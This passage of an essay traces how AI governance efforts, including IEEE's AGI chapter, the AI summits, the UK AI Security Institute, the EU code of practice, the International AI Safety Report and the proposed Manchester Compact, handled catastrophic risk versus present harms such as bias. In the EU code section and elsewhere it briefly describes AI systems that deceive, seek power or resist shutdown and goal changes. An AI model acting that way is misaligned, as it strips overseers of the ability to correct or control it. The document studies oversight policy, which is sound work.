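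The wider framing had defenders, including Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company. Chowdhury liked the summit's motto of welfare and happiness for all because it made those subjects respectable. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, quotes Chowdhury as saying that no credible Western summit would have used such a motto. This argument resembles the favourable case for IEEE's guide, except that the subject made respectable here was human flourishing.

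Perrigo also reports that the speeches in New Delhi went well beyond the declaration. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI possible within five years. A decade earlier, IEEE's AGI committee had struggled to get such prospects taken seriously. The heads of the leading companies now described them from the main stage, but that was not enough to get governments to include them in the declaration.

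*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism from the ethics side. It argues that societal impact was never central to the summits and that hosts have now sidelined it altogether. The Bletchley text supports the first claim, since it gave present harms a paragraph but no programme. The paper also observes that ethics and safety groups have both moved to events outside the official programme, such as AI Safety Connect and a symposium on participatory AI. This gives some support to Seth Baum's proposal that the two camps work together.

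### A safety institute becomes a security institute

The British government told Parliament in 2023 that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test and research advanced models. At the launch, the government gave the institute a remit as broad as IEEE's, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government said the aim was to protect citizens from people who would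 use AI against them, and that public confidence in AI's security would help the economy grow. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. If so, bias had never been a large part of that work, and the announcement mainly ruled out work the institute might have done later.

Here a body narrowed its remit by giving up ethics. The change could also have drawn attention away from the AGI committee's concern, because "security" suggests an attacker, and a system can resist shutdown without one. A security institute could reasonably have worked only on terrorism and fraud.

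On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help to build their successors. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these will work on more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. IEEE's AGI committee had made a similar argument in 2016, but its members were volunteers with other jobs, and nobody in government was waiting for their advice.

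The narrower remit disadvantaged people who face present harms. Someone denied a loan by a biased system can still go to Britain's data protection and equality regulators, but the government's main centre of expertise on advanced AI no longer deals with such bias.

The United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brookings notes that the center still convenes the international network of such institutes. In both countries, the staff and their testing work remained after the name change.

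### Which risks the European code makes compulsory

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

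Under that chapter, a developer must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. These are nearly the same concerns the AGI committee had about corrigibility and instrumental goals, though the European definition is blunter than anything in IEEE's chapter.

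The chapter addresses fundamental rights at an earlier step and with weaker requirements. The developer lists the risks its model might pose, and must consider public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, and only those need a full assessment. Suppose a model writes slightly worse job references for women than for men. The developer should notice this while making the list, but if it judges that the effect isn't systemic, the chapter requires nothing more. It can't exclude loss of control from full assessment in this way, however unlikely it thinks the danger is.

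The experts' first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control. Their third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a set of risks that developers could choose to consider, and civil society groups protested. Nearly the reverse happened at IEEE, where data protection became a general principle and corrigibility disappeared.

The comparison is a little unfair to the code, because the AI Act deals with discrimination elsewhere. It bans some practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and puts duties on companies that supply or use AI for hiring, credit and other sensitive decisions. An engineer who read only the safety and security chapter would get a one-sided picture of European law, just as one who read only IEEE's First Edition would have got a one-sided picture of AI's dangers, but the European engineer could find the rest in the Act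 itself.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign still has a duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, and has to show the Commission some other way that it has done so. From August 2026 the Act allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An engineer at such a company who asks for time to test whether a model resists shutdown can now point to a legal duty, where in 2016 the engineer could only have pointed to a candidate recommendation.

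Having separate chapters also let companies choose which to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the one on safety and security, and turned down those on transparency and copyright. No one had to settle a dispute about copyright before xAI could make commitments on weapons. Evidently, a developer can be willing to accept rules on catastrophic risk without accepting rules on more immediate problems.

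### One report for both kinds of risk

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared just before the Paris summit. The latest edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it.

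The 2026 edition sorts risks by how they arise. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks cover the labour market and threats to human autonomy, such as people relying too heavily on AI. Each group mixes harms already happening with ones that may never happen. IEEE had put its AGI chapter under "Future Technology Concerns", which classified AGI mainly by how far off it was. The 2026 edition groups loss of control with everyday chatbot errors, as a different and possibly much worse kind of malfunction.

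For each risk, the International AI Safety Report sets out what researchers know, where the evidence is thin and what makes it hard for policymakers to act. This format means it can treat an uncertain danger such as loss of control seriously while reporting that experts differ widely on how likely it is, and explaining why. It also doesn't have to recommend a policy. IEEE's committees had to turn their material into recommendations that the wider initiative would accept, and disagreement is much harder to accommodate in a recommendation than in a summary of evidence. The report's writers also had full discretion over its content, whereas IEEE's AGI committee needed reviewers to approve its chapter.

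Even so, the report no longer gives both equal space. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI market. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities, so it dropped those sections. It still covers some effects on daily life, through its sections on labour and human autonomy, but the 2025 edition is more useful to a reader interested in discrimination.

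Brookings found the 2026 edition notably concrete about tools for testing models and reducing their risks, and about how ready institutions are. Governments made little public use of the report. They did not mention it in the near-final Paris text or the New Delhi declaration, although its publication was timed for both summits.

### What went with the concern keeping its place

Four features might protect a contested subject: its own section, named authors with reputations at stake, legal duties, and a body assigned to work on it. The table shows which of these each effort had.

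| Effort | Own section | Named authors | Legal duties | Dedicated body | What became of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE's drafts, 2016–17 | yes | yes | no | a volunteer committee | left out in 2019 |
| Summit declarations | at Bletchley and Seoul | no | no | none | gone from the text by Paris |
| UK institute | no | its directors | no | yes | kept after the 2025 renaming |
| EU code | yes | yes | yes | the Commission's AI Office | kept through every draft |
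| International AI Safety Report | yes | yes | no | a staffed secretariat | kept in both editions |

Giving catastrophic risk its own section did not keep it in later versions. IEEE dropped a whole chapter on it, and the next summit hosts didn't repeat an earlier summit's strong paragraph. Such a section survives only if whoever writes the next version wants it or can't easily remove it. Naming the authors wasn't enough either, since IEEE named all six members of its AGI committee. Unlike them, Bengio has authority over the entire report.

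The three lasting efforts have paid staff or legal duties, and IEEE's chapter had neither. Someone employed to study loss of control will still be studying it after a summit has moved on to investment, and a legal duty stays in force until legislators repeal it. A volunteer committee that misses a deadline drops out, which may be what happened at IEEE.

This is limited evidence. The three efforts are closely connected, because Bengio helped lead the drafting of the European code and the British institute houses the report's secretariat. Their success could owe more to a small group of committed people than to any design. They are also young. IEEE's chapter lasted a little over two years in public, and by December 2026 the finished code had existed for only 17 months. A British government could also easily close the institute.

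They were also narrower than IEEE's guide. Two narrowed further by giving up work on present harms, and the European code made assessing discrimination optional. Catastrophic risk may have kept its place because other subjects lost theirs. But the European code could have required an assessment of discrimination and still kept loss of control, so at least there the loss to ethics was a choice.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

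The newest attempt at an international agreement gives human control first place. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
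- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The ability to step in is close to what IEEE's AGI committee meant by corrigibility, though the committee's wording also covered whether the system would resist, while Burnham's is about what people can do. The announcement calls AI that builds itself a "dangerous tipping point" but doesn't use the words "catastrophic" or "existential". It doesn't mention bias, privacy or discrimination either. The guardrail on AI as a force for good is so loosely worded that it could cover them, but a government could also sign without doing anything about them. The compact's scope is therefore closer to the British institute's present remit than to that of IEEE's guide.

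The four principles are still only a proposal. Burnham described them as the start of a conversation, according to a transcript published by Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned him (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so for now none of the principles is legally binding.

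Independent checking will probably be the hardest to agree on. Burnham suggested to the committee that experts might work inside the AI companies, an idea that is not in the written version. Liam Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham answered that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace and wanted governments to intervene.

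The compact also needs the support of the United States, where most of the leading models come from. In New Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios said his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", yet it endorsed that summit's voluntary declaration. Washington could more easily sign a compact without binding duties, but the next G20 host could also more easily ignore it. Britain has a year to find out whether it can get binding duties before the leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).
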